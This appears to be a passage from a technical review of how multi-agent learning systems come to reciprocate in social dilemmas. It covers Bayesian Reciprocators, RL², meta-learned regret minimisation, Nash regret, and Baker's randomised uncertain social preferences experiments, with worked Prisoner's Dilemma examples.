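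The researchers simulated evolution in a population of ten made up of Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. At each step, a randomly chosen player copied the type of another, usually one with high earnings, or occasionally switched to a random type. The researchers then calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

At an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players did best when each pair played only one or two games together. With three or more games, Reciprocators were the most common type. With nine games per pair, they stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates below 30%. At higher error rates, Reciprocators had to play longer with each partner to succeed, because players needed more evidence to work out each other's types. Reciprocators also outcompeted players that tried to keep their total earnings equal to their partners'.

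In another set of simulations, each pair met only once, but other players could sometimes watch. Reciprocators became the most common type once enough interactions were public, with no change to their rule. Watching others made altruists easier to recognise, because they gave even to players known to be selfish. If enough interactions were public, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes. Errors in what players saw were more damaging, and selfish players won once the rate of these errors reached 7.5%, even with every interaction public.

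### Competing in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether a general rule would lose to strategies designed for one game, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 100. The rival strategies included always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and a strategy designed to extort a larger share of the gains. They also included win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, and Forgiver, which defects once after being exploited and then returns to cooperation.

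Without Reciprocators, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved simultaneously and Forgiver when they took turns, but always-defect did better than both under most conditions. Once Reciprocators joined, they were the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested, in both versions of the game. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down when the error rate exceeded 10%, whereas Reciprocators still did best at two to three times that rate. Always-defect still won when games were very short or errors very frequent.

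Reciprocators cope with errors by considering a partner's whole record. Suppose Bob is 95% sure that Alice is a Reciprocator, with the other 5% split equally between the remaining types. If she then keeps, he is still about 67% sure, and he will still pay 1 to give her 3. At the start of their relationship, the same action would have made him stop giving. Forgiving tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates after 66% of defections, no matter how its partner has behaved before.

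The comparison favours the Reciprocator in one respect. Its starting beliefs include every type in the tournament, so they already cover the possibility that a co-player might be playing, for example, tit-for-tat, and it can calculate what that strategy would do next. These results don't show how well it would handle a strategy that is not on its list. The researchers suggest that future versions could discover new types themselves.

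### Training two policies for each game

The Reciprocator chooses from a short list of actions with stated payoffs, and a gridworld does not provide such a list. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method learns how to cooperate in each game separately. It trains one policy on the sum of both players' rewards and another on each player's own reward, then switches between the two during play.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game from both the partner's actual move and the cooperative move. It estimates the partner's gain as the difference in the partner's average reward between the two. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps, then goes back to cooperating. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained, by a safety factor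 α greater than 1.

In the running example at δ = 0.9, defecting once against a cooperator gains the partner 2 points. Each round of mutual defection then costs it 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, so with α = 1.5 the punishment lasts two rounds. The researchers prove that, without errors, a fully informed partner does best by cooperating if permanent mutual defection would cost it more than its largest possible one-step gain divided by δ. For a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this condition becomes

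(R − P)/(1 − δ) > (T − R)/δ, which rearranges to δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is again the critical discount factor. In the low-gain game at δ = 0.7, even permanent defection would reduce the partner's payoff by only about 3.3 points, less than the 4 points it gains by defecting once. No punishment is long enough to deter it, so this construction depends on how much the partner values future payoffs in a way that the Reciprocator does not.

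In the coin-collecting game described earlier, two of these agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 earned by two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, the switching agent lost 14 points, while an unconditional cooperator lost 56. Its partners earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by acting selfishly, so they had a reason to cooperate. The construction also worked in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2.

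Judging a partner by the effects of its moves was essential. Another agent switched permanently to selfish play if its partner made any move that differed from the cooperative policy. It treated harmless differences as defection, so two such agents averaged only 2 points each in the coin game.

The method can be reused in other games, but the trained policies cannot. The researchers trained agents for 40,000 games in the coin game and 38,000 in Pong, and tested each agent in the game it had trained on. A new map or new rewards could require new policies. The agent must also simulate the game during play and know its partner's rewards.

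People seem not to need this preparation. Kleiman-Weiner reports that anonymous pairs reciprocated in simple grid games even when the game changed after every interaction. His model of their behaviour uses planning instead of training. Each player cooperates by working out the best joint plan for the pair and carrying out its own part, and competes by planning the best response to what it expects the other player to do. The model infers whether the other player intends to cooperate or compete and responds in kind, but it has to know the rules and rewards of each new game to plan.

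### What the hand-written rule leaves out

The Reciprocator likewise needs both players' payoffs. Without them, it cannot determine whether Alice saved 1 point or 10 by refusing, or how much Bob lost.

Even with full information, the agent values only players of its own type, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". Suppose Bob refuses to give to Alice and she gives to him anyway. A Reciprocator in her place would not have given, so Bob concludes that she is probably an altruist, and his belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 0.095. He will then refuse to give up 1 to give her 3. The agent's utility also gives no weight to a known tit-for-tat player's payoffs, even if cooperating with that player would earn it more in the long run.

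Once such an agent has identified an unconditional cooperator, it may defect against that player as often as against an unconditional defector. The usual test for reciprocity, which compares the agent's behavior toward those two co-players, would then show none, even though the agent would still cooperate with a copy of itself.

The simulations also do not show that an agent could learn this rule. The researchers wrote every type of agent by hand, and evolution changed only how common each type was. No agent discovered the utility function through reinforcement learning, which usually fails to produce even tit-for-tat when selfish learners train together.

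## How do agents learn to play matrix games they have not seen?

The Bayesian Reciprocator handles unfamiliar payoffs because its designers wrote its rule in terms of payoffs. A learning agent would have to acquire such a rule from experience. One approach trains a recurrent network that adapts as it plays each new game, and another trains a network as part of an algorithm that calculates equilibria. Both can produce good play in new games that resemble the training games. However, most of this work scores agents on how close they come to an equilibrium, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

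### Fast learning inside slow learning

Duan and colleagues introduced RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", in 2016. It closely resembles the recurrent method in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The slow learning happens in the outer loop and the fast learning in the inner loop. Training on matrix games works as follows.

1. Draw a payoff table from the game distribution and reset the hidden state to its starting value.
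2. Give the network its own previous action, the co-player's previous action and the reward it received. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action.
3. Pick an action at random using these probabilities, look up the payoffs, and repeat for the remaining rounds without resetting the hidden state.
4. After a batch of games, adjust the weights so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely.
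5. Draw new payoff tables and start again.

In symbols, the hidden state in round t is

h_t = f_θ(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, b_{t−1}, r_{t−1}),

where a and b are the two players' actions, r is the agent's reward and θ stands for the weights. Whatever the agent learns about a game has to be stored in h. At test time step 4 is left out.

Suppose the game distribution contains only two games, and the agent cannot see the payoffs. The matching game gives each player 1 point if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The mismatching game gives each player 1 point only if their actions differ. The co-player always chooses the first action. An agent that does the same scores 10 points over ten rounds of the matching game and 0 over ten rounds of the mismatching game, an average of 5. RL² can find a better policy, which is to start with the first action, keep it if it scores a point, and switch if it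 doesn't. This policy scores 10 points in the matching game and 9 in the mismatching game. The weights store the rule for switching, and the hidden state records which game the agent is in.

Step 4 counts rewards from the whole game, so an action that earns nothing immediately can still become more likely if it reveals something that raises later rewards. Without the reset, the agent would begin each game with conclusions drawn from the previous payoff table.

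### When the co-player adapts too

In self-play, the co-player's behaviour changes during each game as its hidden state adapts, and between games as training updates its weights. An agent may therefore learn a good response to a version of the co-player that the next update replaces.

The switching agent in the example does badly with a copy of itself. In the mismatching game, both copies open with the first action and earn 0. Both then switch to the second action, earn 0 again, and keep switching together for all ten rounds. The agent's average over the two games falls from 9.5 to 5. If each copy instead switches with probability 0.5 after earning nothing, they earn about 8 points each in the mismatching game and 9 on average.

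Two agents with separate weights can get back to 9.5 if one learns to switch and the other learns to stay put. But two agents that had both learned to stay put would earn nothing if they were later paired in the mismatching game. A high score in self-play can therefore depend on a convention between two particular agents as well as on their ability to work out the game.

RL² gives the network enough memory to play tit-for-tat, but it does not remove the problem that selfish learners face when they train together in social dilemmas.

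### Random games of coordination and conflict

Mali (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Complex Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, adapted RL² to fully decentralised self-play, in which each agent learns independently, without sharing experience. The agents trained on random coordination games, which reward players for making compatible choices, and random zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

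Mali reports that the agents adapted with little experience and generalised across varied games, as measured by Nash regret. The thesis summary gives no figures, and the abstract of the related journal article calls the approach "a theoretical proof of concept". The study is therefore evidence that decentralised RL² can work in matrix games, but it does not establish how well the agents play or how different a new game can be before they fail.

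The same thesis covers social dilemmas, but in separate experiments that each use a single type of game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, cooperation emerged when the links between agents changed according to how often they cooperated. In a Public Goods Game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, agents cooperated considerably more when they could see a longer history of the other players' behaviour. The RL² experiments varied the payoffs, but in coordination and zero-sum games rather than social dilemmas.

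### What Nash regret measures

Nash regret asks how much each player could gain by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same, and adds up the answers. If uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff when the players use the strategies σ, then

Nash regret(σ) = Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ],

where σᵢ′ ranges over player i's possible strategies and σ₋ᵢ is what the others are doing. The score is 0 at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by deviating alone, and positive everywhere else.

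In one round of the running example, two cooperators earn 2 each. Either could earn 4 by defecting, a gain of 2, so the Nash regret is 4. Two defectors earn 0 each, and either would fall to −2 by cooperating, so the Nash regret is 0. The table gives the scores for all four kinds of game.

| Game (T, R, P, S), played once | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
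| Prisoner's Dilemma (4, 2, 0, −2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt (1, 2, 0, −2) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chicken (3, 2, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmony (8, 10, 4, 6) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A lower score is better, so the measure favours defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperation in Harmony. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection get the same score, even though mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns them nothing.

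The running example is an extreme case because the players' Nash regret equals their combined payoff. Both are 2p + 2q when the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, so an algorithm that minimises Nash regret also minimises what the players earn together. This equality depends on the example's payoffs, but in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection has zero Nash regret and mutual cooperation has positive Nash regret.

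An experimenter could instead apply the measure to strategies for the whole repeated game. At δ = 0.9, two grim players would then score 0, because defecting at once would earn a player 4 instead of 20. Two unconditional cooperators would score 40, because each could raise its payoff from 20 to 40 by always defecting. This version no longer penalises cooperation enforced by a threat, but it does penalise cooperation that others could exploit. Two unconditional defectors also score 0, so the measure still does not distinguish stable cooperation from stable defection.

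Nash regret suits zero-sum games, where the players' combined payoff never changes. In coordination games, it shows whether players have reached an equilibrium but not whether that equilibrium is a good one. Suppose both players earn 1 by matching on the first action and 3 by matching on the second. Their Nash regret is 0 in both cases. The Stag Hunt is a coordination game, so a random sample of coordination games may include some Stag Hunts, but a Nash regret of 0 would not show whether the agents had cooperated in them.

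### Learning an algorithm that finds equilibria

Other researchers train networks to help calculate an equilibrium. They start from algorithms that minimise regret, which here means how much more a player would have earned by always using some other action. After every step, the algorithm receives the payoff that each available action would have earned, whereas an RL² agent receives only the payoff of its chosen action.

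A common algorithm of this type, regret matching, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative. Suppose two players in the running example each start by cooperating half the time. Against each other, cooperating would earn 0 on average and defecting would earn 2, while the mixture earns 1. The regret is therefore −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting, so both players defect from the second step on.

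In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy of regret-minimising players approaches a Nash equilibrium. General-purpose algorithms start afresh on each game, even when they have solved thousands of similar ones. Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023), in *Learning not to Regret*, trained a recurrent network on games sampled from a distribution so that it would need fewer steps to approach an equilibrium in the next game.

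In one version of the method, the network chooses the strategy directly, which can work well on games like those in training but comes with no guarantee on other games. In the other version, the network predicts the next step's regret, and the algorithm adds this prediction to the accumulated regret before applying regret matching. As long as the predictions stay within fixed bounds, average regret shrinks towards zero in any game; bad predictions can slow this but not prevent it. On a distribution of poker endgames, the reported improvements over algorithms without this training are more than tenfold.

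That training method treated the other player's behaviour as given. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails when the algorithm controls both players. Each player learns to beat the other's current strategy, so in rock-paper-scissors they can keep cycling through the three moves. The paper's new training objective accounts for how a change in one player's strategy affects the other's. In matrix games, it minimises exploitability at every step. For two-player zero-sum games, exploitability is the Nash regret averaged over the players.

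The researchers trained the networks for 32 steps per game on versions of rock-paper-scissors with two payoffs randomly altered. On games from this distribution, the trained algorithms often came ten times closer to equilibrium than the standard ones, and they stayed ahead when run for 64 steps. In poker endgames, the versions with a guarantee took about 20 steps to bring exploitability down to 0.1, compared with 33 for the best standard algorithm. However, each step took about three times as long, so the method saves time only if evaluating a position is slow.

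### Leaving the training distribution

The same researchers froze the networks trained on rock-paper-scissors and ran them on random matrix games. All the trained algorithms did much worse. Those that chose strategies directly seemed not to converge, while those with a guarantee still converged, but more slowly than untrained general-purpose algorithms.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. In these games, regret minimisation guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. The players' actions may be correlated, but no player could earn more on average by committing to a single action instead. A coarse correlated equilibrium with no correlation is a Nash equilibrium, so the researchers trained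 a network to reduce the correlation.

In one experiment, researchers used a two-player game with three actions per player and varied η, the payoff both players receive in one of the nine outcomes. Training games had η between 0 and 0.5. On 64 games from that range, both trained algorithms found strategies from which neither player could gain more than 0.0001 by deviating alone. The best standard algorithm did so in 54% of the games. But when the researchers drew η from between −1 and 0, the trained algorithms no longer reached a Nash equilibrium.

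A possible reason is that the network learned to adjust in only one direction. In equilibrium, the first player chooses the second action with probability (1 − η)/(3 − η), which is 0.2 at η = 0.5, one third at η = 0 and 0.5 at η = −1. This probability was below one third in every training game and above one third in every test game outside the training range.

Some learned algorithms transfer better. An early example is *Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021), which builds a collection of strategies for a game and trains a network to choose the mixture of them that the next strategy should learn to beat. The researchers trained this network on randomly generated "Games of Skill", which are designed to share the structure of certain real games, and also tested it on unseen games with that structure from a published collection.

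*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested its algorithms on games further from the training games. It used a language-model system called AlphaEvolve to search for better rules for choosing the mixture, then tested the rules on 1,000 random matrix games to check that they were not tailored to the games used in the search. The two discovered rules reached lower exploitability than every established alternative for two different payoff distributions. These rules seem to depend less on particular payoffs than the networks trained on rock-paper-scissors did, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. If one of the random games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, the scoring would again reward the algorithm for finding mutual defection.

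### Guarantees for similar games

Theoretical work gives conditions under which experience with earlier games is guaranteed to help. According to Sychrovský and colleagues, Harris and colleagues proved in 2022 that starting each new game from strategies found in previous ones speeds up convergence. The players must have the same set of strategies in every game, and the benefit depends on how similar the games are. *Multi-Agent Meta-Reinforcement Learning* proves faster convergence for similar tasks in Markov games, where the players' actions also change the state of the environment, as they do in a gridworld.

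A standard bound for gradient-based learning shows why similarity helps. Let D be the distance from the starting strategy to the best fixed strategy, and let G be a limit on the size of the gradients. With a suitable step size, average regret after N rounds is at most

D × G / √N.

Halving D cuts the number of rounds needed to reach the same bound to a quarter. A good way to reduce D is to start from the average of the strategies that worked in earlier games.

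This notion of similarity is unhelpful for one-shot dilemmas. Defection is the best fixed strategy in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so a learner that has seen only such games would start by defecting and have nothing left to learn. By this standard, the running example and the low-gain game, (10, 6, 5, 0), are as similar as two games can be, even though at δ = 0.7 only the running example can sustain cooperation in repeated play. If half the games were Harmony games instead, the average starting point would be to cooperate half the time. Many algorithms already start there, so the earlier games would give no advantage.

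### Choosing a better equilibrium

Sychrovský and colleagues suggest that future work could train their general-sum method to maximise the players' total payoff. In a Stag Hunt, this could favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection, since both are equilibria. It would not help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who sometimes cooperates would earn more by always defecting, so even a coarse correlated equilibrium cannot include cooperation.

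The situation changes if players choose between strategies for the whole repeated game. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the choice between grim and always-defect is a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players use grim and another in which both always defect. An algorithm trained to maximise total payoff could learn to select the first. It would also have to detect when that equilibrium disappears, as it does in the low-gain game at δ = 0.7, where always-defect is the better reply to grim. The experiments with RL² and learned regret minimisers did not test agents on this choice.

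## Do varied and uncertain payoffs teach agents to reciprocate?

Selfish learners usually settle on mutual defection in the running example, even at δ = 0.9, where two grim players would also be in equilibrium. Baker trained agents to reach a cooperative outcome without giving them a rule of reciprocity or rewarding them for reciprocating. The method, called randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), makes agents share some of their rewards during training. The amounts change every episode, and the agents have only unreliable information about them. Baker then tested the agents in the original game with the sharing switched off.

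### New relationships in every episode

At the start of each training episode, the program splits the agents into groups, choosing with equal probability among the possible sets of group sizes. When there are only two agents, they form a pair in half of the episodes. In the other half, each is alone and keeps its own rewards.

For each agent in a group, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the agent's own reward and another for each other member's reward. It then scales these numbers to add up to 1 and uses them as weights. An agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its partner trains on 75% of its own reward plus 25% of its partner's. The partner's weights come from separate draws, so the two agents may differ widely in how much weight they give each other's reward.

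Each agent sees these weights with random noise added, and also sees how strong the noise is. The program draws the noise strengths separately for each agent, between 0 and a maximum, σmax. One agent may therefore know almost exactly how the two agents are related while the other can barely tell.

### What sharing does to the payoffs

Let w be the weight an agent puts on its co-player's reward, so that it trains on (1 − w) × its own reward + w × the co-player's reward. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator gives the agent 4 and the co-player −2, which becomes 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w. Cooperating with a defector becomes −2(1 − w) + 4w = 6w − 2. The other two payoffs stay the same because both players receive equal amounts, so (4, 2, 0, −2) turns into

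(T, R, P, S) = (4 − 6w, 2, 0, 6w − 2).

| w, the same for both players | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Game | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 0, −2) | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | (2.8, 2, 0, −0.8) | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | Borderline | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 2, 0, 1) | Harmony | Not needed |

In this game, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the co-player's by 4, whatever the co-player does. In a single round, the agent does better by cooperating if 4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3. Greed and fear disappear at the same weight, so when both players have the same w, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony without becoming a Stag Hunt or Chicken. When their weights differ, one player can face Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs while the other faces Harmony payoffs.

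A paired agent has w below 1/3 when the number it draws for its partner is less than half the number it draws for itself, which happens a quarter of the time. Including the episodes in which agents stand alone, defection is the better single-round move for an agent in 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 62.5%, of training episodes. So Baker did not simply replace the dilemma with an easier game, but no dilemma in training had a critical discount factor above 0.5, the value in the test game.

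### Why not knowing favours reacting

Baker compares RUSP to a cooperative game in which only one agent knows the team's task. The others have to watch that agent and follow its lead. Similarly, an agent that does not know whether its co-player is friend or foe can learn something from how the co-player behaves.

Suppose Alice's information about her relationship with Bob is too noisy to use. Bob knows all the weights and makes whichever move is better for him in a single round. Alice knows there is a 1/2 chance that they are a pair, in which case her weight on his reward averages 1/2, so her expected weight w is 1/4. Cooperating changes her expected training reward by 6w − 2 = −0.5, so she should start by defecting.

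If Bob cooperates in the first round, Alice can be sure they are a pair, because he would have defected if he stood alone. Her expected weight rises to 1/2, and cooperating now gains her 1 point per round. If Bob defects, the chance that they are a pair falls to

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2) = 0.2.

Alice's expected weight is then 0.1, and cooperating would lower her expected payoff by 1.4. She does best by copying Bob, even if she cares only about the current round.

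If Alice copies Bob, even a selfish Bob has a reason to cooperate, because doing so makes her cooperate in the next round. But once selfish players cooperate too, cooperation is weaker evidence that a player is a friend, and Alice needs another reason to cooperate in return, such as the threat that Bob will retaliate. The example explains why a learner would start to react to its co-player, but not why two learners would settle on cooperation.

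It also depends on Bob knowing something that Alice does not. If both saw the same noisy weights, she would learn nothing new about their relationship from his moves.

### Results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Baker used RUSP to train recurrent networks on the repeated game in which selfish agents had learned to always defect. Each test lasted exactly ten rounds, with w = 0 and no noise, and the results are averages over ten independent training runs. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σmax was higher. They also defected more against always-defect than against always-cooperate, so they had not just learned to cooperate with everyone. Reciprocity was less stable when the agents trained without noise.

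Baker then varied what the two agents knew about each other, keeping σmax at 0.5.

| What the two agents saw in training | Play against a copy | Play against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise of separately drawn strengths | Cooperation | Punished defection |
| Separate noise of the same strength | Cooperation | Often kept cooperating |
| Exactly the same noisy weights | Defection | Defection |

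The agents learned to reciprocate only when they had different information about their relationship, as the example with Alice and Bob suggests. Noise alone was not enough. Reciprocity was strongest when one agent could also be better informed than the other.

Another experiment changed how the program drew the weights, using a setting α that controlled how "hard" the groups were. At α = 1 the draws were uniform, as before, while at α = 100 nearly all of them were close to 1, so paired agents shared their rewards almost equally. The chance that defection stays dominant for an agent in a pair is 1/2^(α+1), which is a quarter at α = 1 and practically zero at α = 100. Agents learned reciprocity faster with softer groups and with more noise, and they never learned it with hard groups and no noise.

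At that extreme, training consists almost entirely of two games, the original Prisoner's Dilemma and a Harmony game with payoffs close to (1, 2, 0, 1). The agents can see which game they are in, so they can memorise one action for each and ignore the co-player. Softer groups also include games between these two. This is the study's best evidence that a wider range of payoffs makes agents less likely to memorise responses, although all those payoffs come from one underlying game.

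Including old versions of the agents in training also made reciprocity much more stable. In most experiments, each agent had a 10% chance of using a policy from earlier in training instead of the latest one. Varied partners therefore contributed to the result along with varied payoffs. Baker did not report a version in which selfish agents trained against a deliberately mixed set of partners.

### An older argument from uncertainty

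Economists had already shown that a small amount of uncertainty can make cooperation rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied players who know exactly how many rounds they will play. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

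The conclusion changes if one player, Col, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat. Take the running example and a chance of 0.1. Col could play grim. This earns 2 per round against tit-for-tat, and at worst loses 2 in total against a self-interested Row. Over n rounds it is worth at least

0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2n − 1.8.

Col earns at most 4 in equilibrium by always defecting, because Row never cooperates after a defection. In a game of 30 rounds or more, Col therefore does better by cooperating until Row defects. A self-interested Row also gains by playing tit-for-tat for most of the game, since any other move would reveal that it is self-interested and end cooperation.

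Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with a defection cannot exceed a fixed limit, however long the game is. If the players reach an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for both of them, the formula for the running example rules out defection while more than 83 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would cooperate in at least the first 917. Kreps and colleagues note that the limit is loose, so cooperation could last longer.

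Their second model is closer to RUSP. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, so that T is less than R. There is again an equilibrium in which both cooperate until near the end, but only if each player is uncertain about the other's payoffs. There are also equilibria without lasting cooperation.

Baker's experiment differs because its games end at random. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium at δ = 0.9 without any uncertainty, so RUSP only helps learners find it. In the second model, a friendly player still loses by cooperating with a defector, as in a Stag Hunt, so it has a reason to stop. But a RUSP agent that knew its weight was above 1/3 would gain in a single round by cooperating even with a defector. RUSP agents have a short-term reason to react to the other player's behavior only when they are unsure of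 the relationship.

The older theory may also explain why RUSP agents still cooperate in the selfish test. Each agent knows that it is selfish, but it cannot see how much its co-player knows. A reviewer of Baker's paper suggested that this uncertainty might be enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues describe a similar case in which Col knows that Row is self-interested, but Row is not sure that Col knows. Row still plays tit-for-tat until near the end, and Col plays along. Baker adds informally that agents generally performed better in selfish tests when told that their information was unreliable, even though it was correct. But this explanation would not cover agents trained without noise, some of which also learned to reciprocate.

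People seem to cooperate for more than one reason. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. But people who could not build reputations also kept cooperating, even after 200 single-round games. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of participants were genuinely altruistic.

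### Learning from other agents' games

Baker also studied indirect reciprocity, in which agents respond to how a co-player has treated others. Each episode had three agents and lasted 20 rounds on average. In each round, two agents chosen at random played while the third watched. A random list of 16 numbers identified each agent to the others for that episode.

In one test, a trained agent watched until the last round, then played for the first time against a co-player that had either always cooperated or always defected. RUSP agents usually responded in kind. Selfish agents and RUSP agents trained without noise did not. The RUSP agents had never played this co-player before, so they must have used what they had seen. But they might have reacted to the amount of defection in the episode without tracking who had defected.

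In a harder test of this, the agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, then watched that partner play an unconditional defector, and finally played both. In some training runs it cooperated up to 60% more with its former partner than with the defector, but it was far from consistent. This behaviour appeared only when training included noise and frequent use of old policies. The test also mixes two kinds of evidence, because the agent had played with its former partner but had only watched the defector.

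Baker's agents had to learn what to remember about one another. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes Chiva Gil's doctoral project, which starts instead from reputations that third-party observers assign according to social norms. The project aims to make indirect reciprocity work in large and varied populations.

### Teams and shared resources

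In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. If only one chooses the other, it loses 2 and the chosen agent earns 1. With only two players, this is the Stag Hunt from the first section, with payoffs (1, 2, 0, −2), but in a larger group, agents can be tempted to switch partners. If Alice switches from Bob to Eve, and both Bob and Eve choose Alice, she earns 3 that round instead of 2.

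Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs, many of which lasted nearly the whole episode. Splitting the agents into groups during training made teams more stable than linking every agent to every other. Baker reports that noise also helped, though a reviewer of the paper found that effect less clear than the benefit of sharing rewards.

Oasis is a physics simulation with three agents and enough food for two. Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and lose 100 when they die. They can eat or attack, and dead agents return after 100 steps. Two agents can do well by teaming up against the third, but each may later be tempted to switch sides. Among selfish agents, deaths were split about equally between the three. After RUSP training with noise, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths. Learning was slow, with 1,000 training iterations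 taking about 3.8 million episodes, and agents assigned to fixed teams still did better.

Baker reports higher rewards and fewer deaths with RUSP in Oasis, but according to the meta-review of the submitted draft, both measures were much the same in every condition. The uneven spread of deaths among agents is better evidence of a coalition than of reciprocity, because no test compared how an agent behaved towards cooperative and hostile co-players.

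The results from two gridworlds have the same gap. In Cleanup, agents must clear waste from a water channel so that apples can grow, and each would rather leave the job to others. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many in one area. RUSP agents earned more in total than selfish agents in both games, and noise made no important difference. But the higher total could come from agents that restrain themselves whatever the others do or, in Cleanup, even from a few agents doing all the cleaning.

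### One underlying game

RUSP changes how agents value a game's outcomes, but the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments always used the same underlying payoff table. Half of all two-agent training episodes also used the test payoffs unchanged. Testing without noise was therefore still within the training distribution, though at its edge. The results show that agents reciprocate in a game they trained on, but give no evidence that this transfers to a new kind of game.

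The agents could not have recognised a new payoff table anyway. Baker lists their inputs in the two-agent game as both players' last moves, the time step and the noisy information about reward sharing, but not the underlying payoffs or the rewards received. A trained agent would therefore play the low-gain game, (10, 6, 5, 0), exactly as it plays the running example, even at δ = 0.7, where cooperation can no longer be sustained, and would score 0 on dilemma recognition however well it reciprocated.

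All of the reported tests used w = 0, so they do not show how far the agents' reciprocity depends on whether they face a dilemma. Baker could have tested this within the original setup by giving a trained agent a weight of w = 0.5, with no noise, and pairing it with an unconditional defector. An agent that responds to its payoffs should then cooperate more than it does at w = 0.

Changing the payoff table moves the critical discount factor and can also change which games appear in training. If agents share rewards in the low-gain game, the payoffs become (10 − 10w, 6, 5, 10w). Greed disappears at w = 0.4 and fear at w = 0.5, so weights in between produce a Stag Hunt. At w = 0.45, for example, the payoffs are (5.5, 6, 5, 4.5). Applying RUSP to several underlying games would therefore cover more of the payoff space, provided agents could tell the games apart.

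According to the meta-review of Baker's paper, two reviewers considered it ground-breaking, while the other two thought it was not ready for publication. The main concerns were a lack of theory and doubts about robustness. Another objection was that the study compared RUSP only with selfish agents, so it cannot show whether RUSP works better than other ways of encouraging cooperation.

### Later work on hidden incentives

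The closest later studies explore parts of the idea but don't repeat Baker's experiment with other payoff tables. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) varies the incentives more directly, using public goods games. In the standard version, players contribute points to a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor and divided equally among everyone. With four players and a factor of 2, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only half a point from it, which creates a dilemma. With a factor of 5, the player gets back 1.25 points, so contributing is the best choice for everyone.

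The study trains agents across games with different degrees of conflict and makes them uncertain about which kind they are playing. It examines whether reputation, steering agents and intrinsic rewards still help agents cooperate. Earlier research found that uncertainty about the environment reduces contributions to public goods in human groups. Baker's results fit this finding, because agents that shared the same uncertain information learned to defect.

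Hidden preferences have also proved useful in games without a dilemma. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) trained partners with different hidden rewards for events in a cooking game and a football game. It also trained an agent to respond as well as possible to each partner, then trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict those responses from past play. With its weights frozen, the transformer adapted to unseen partners within a handful of interactions. This supports Baker's idea that agents can learn to read preferences from behaviour. But the tasks are purely cooperative, so the agent never has to decide whether a partner deserves help.

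*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives agents an extra reward for raising a co-player's return after the co-player helps them and lowering it after the co-player harms them. This teaches the co-player that helping increases its own return. These agents are also called Reciprocators but are unrelated to the Bayesian ones. The method promoted cooperation in multi-step dilemmas while all the agents were still learning. Unlike RUSP, it requires a designer to specify that agents should reciprocate.

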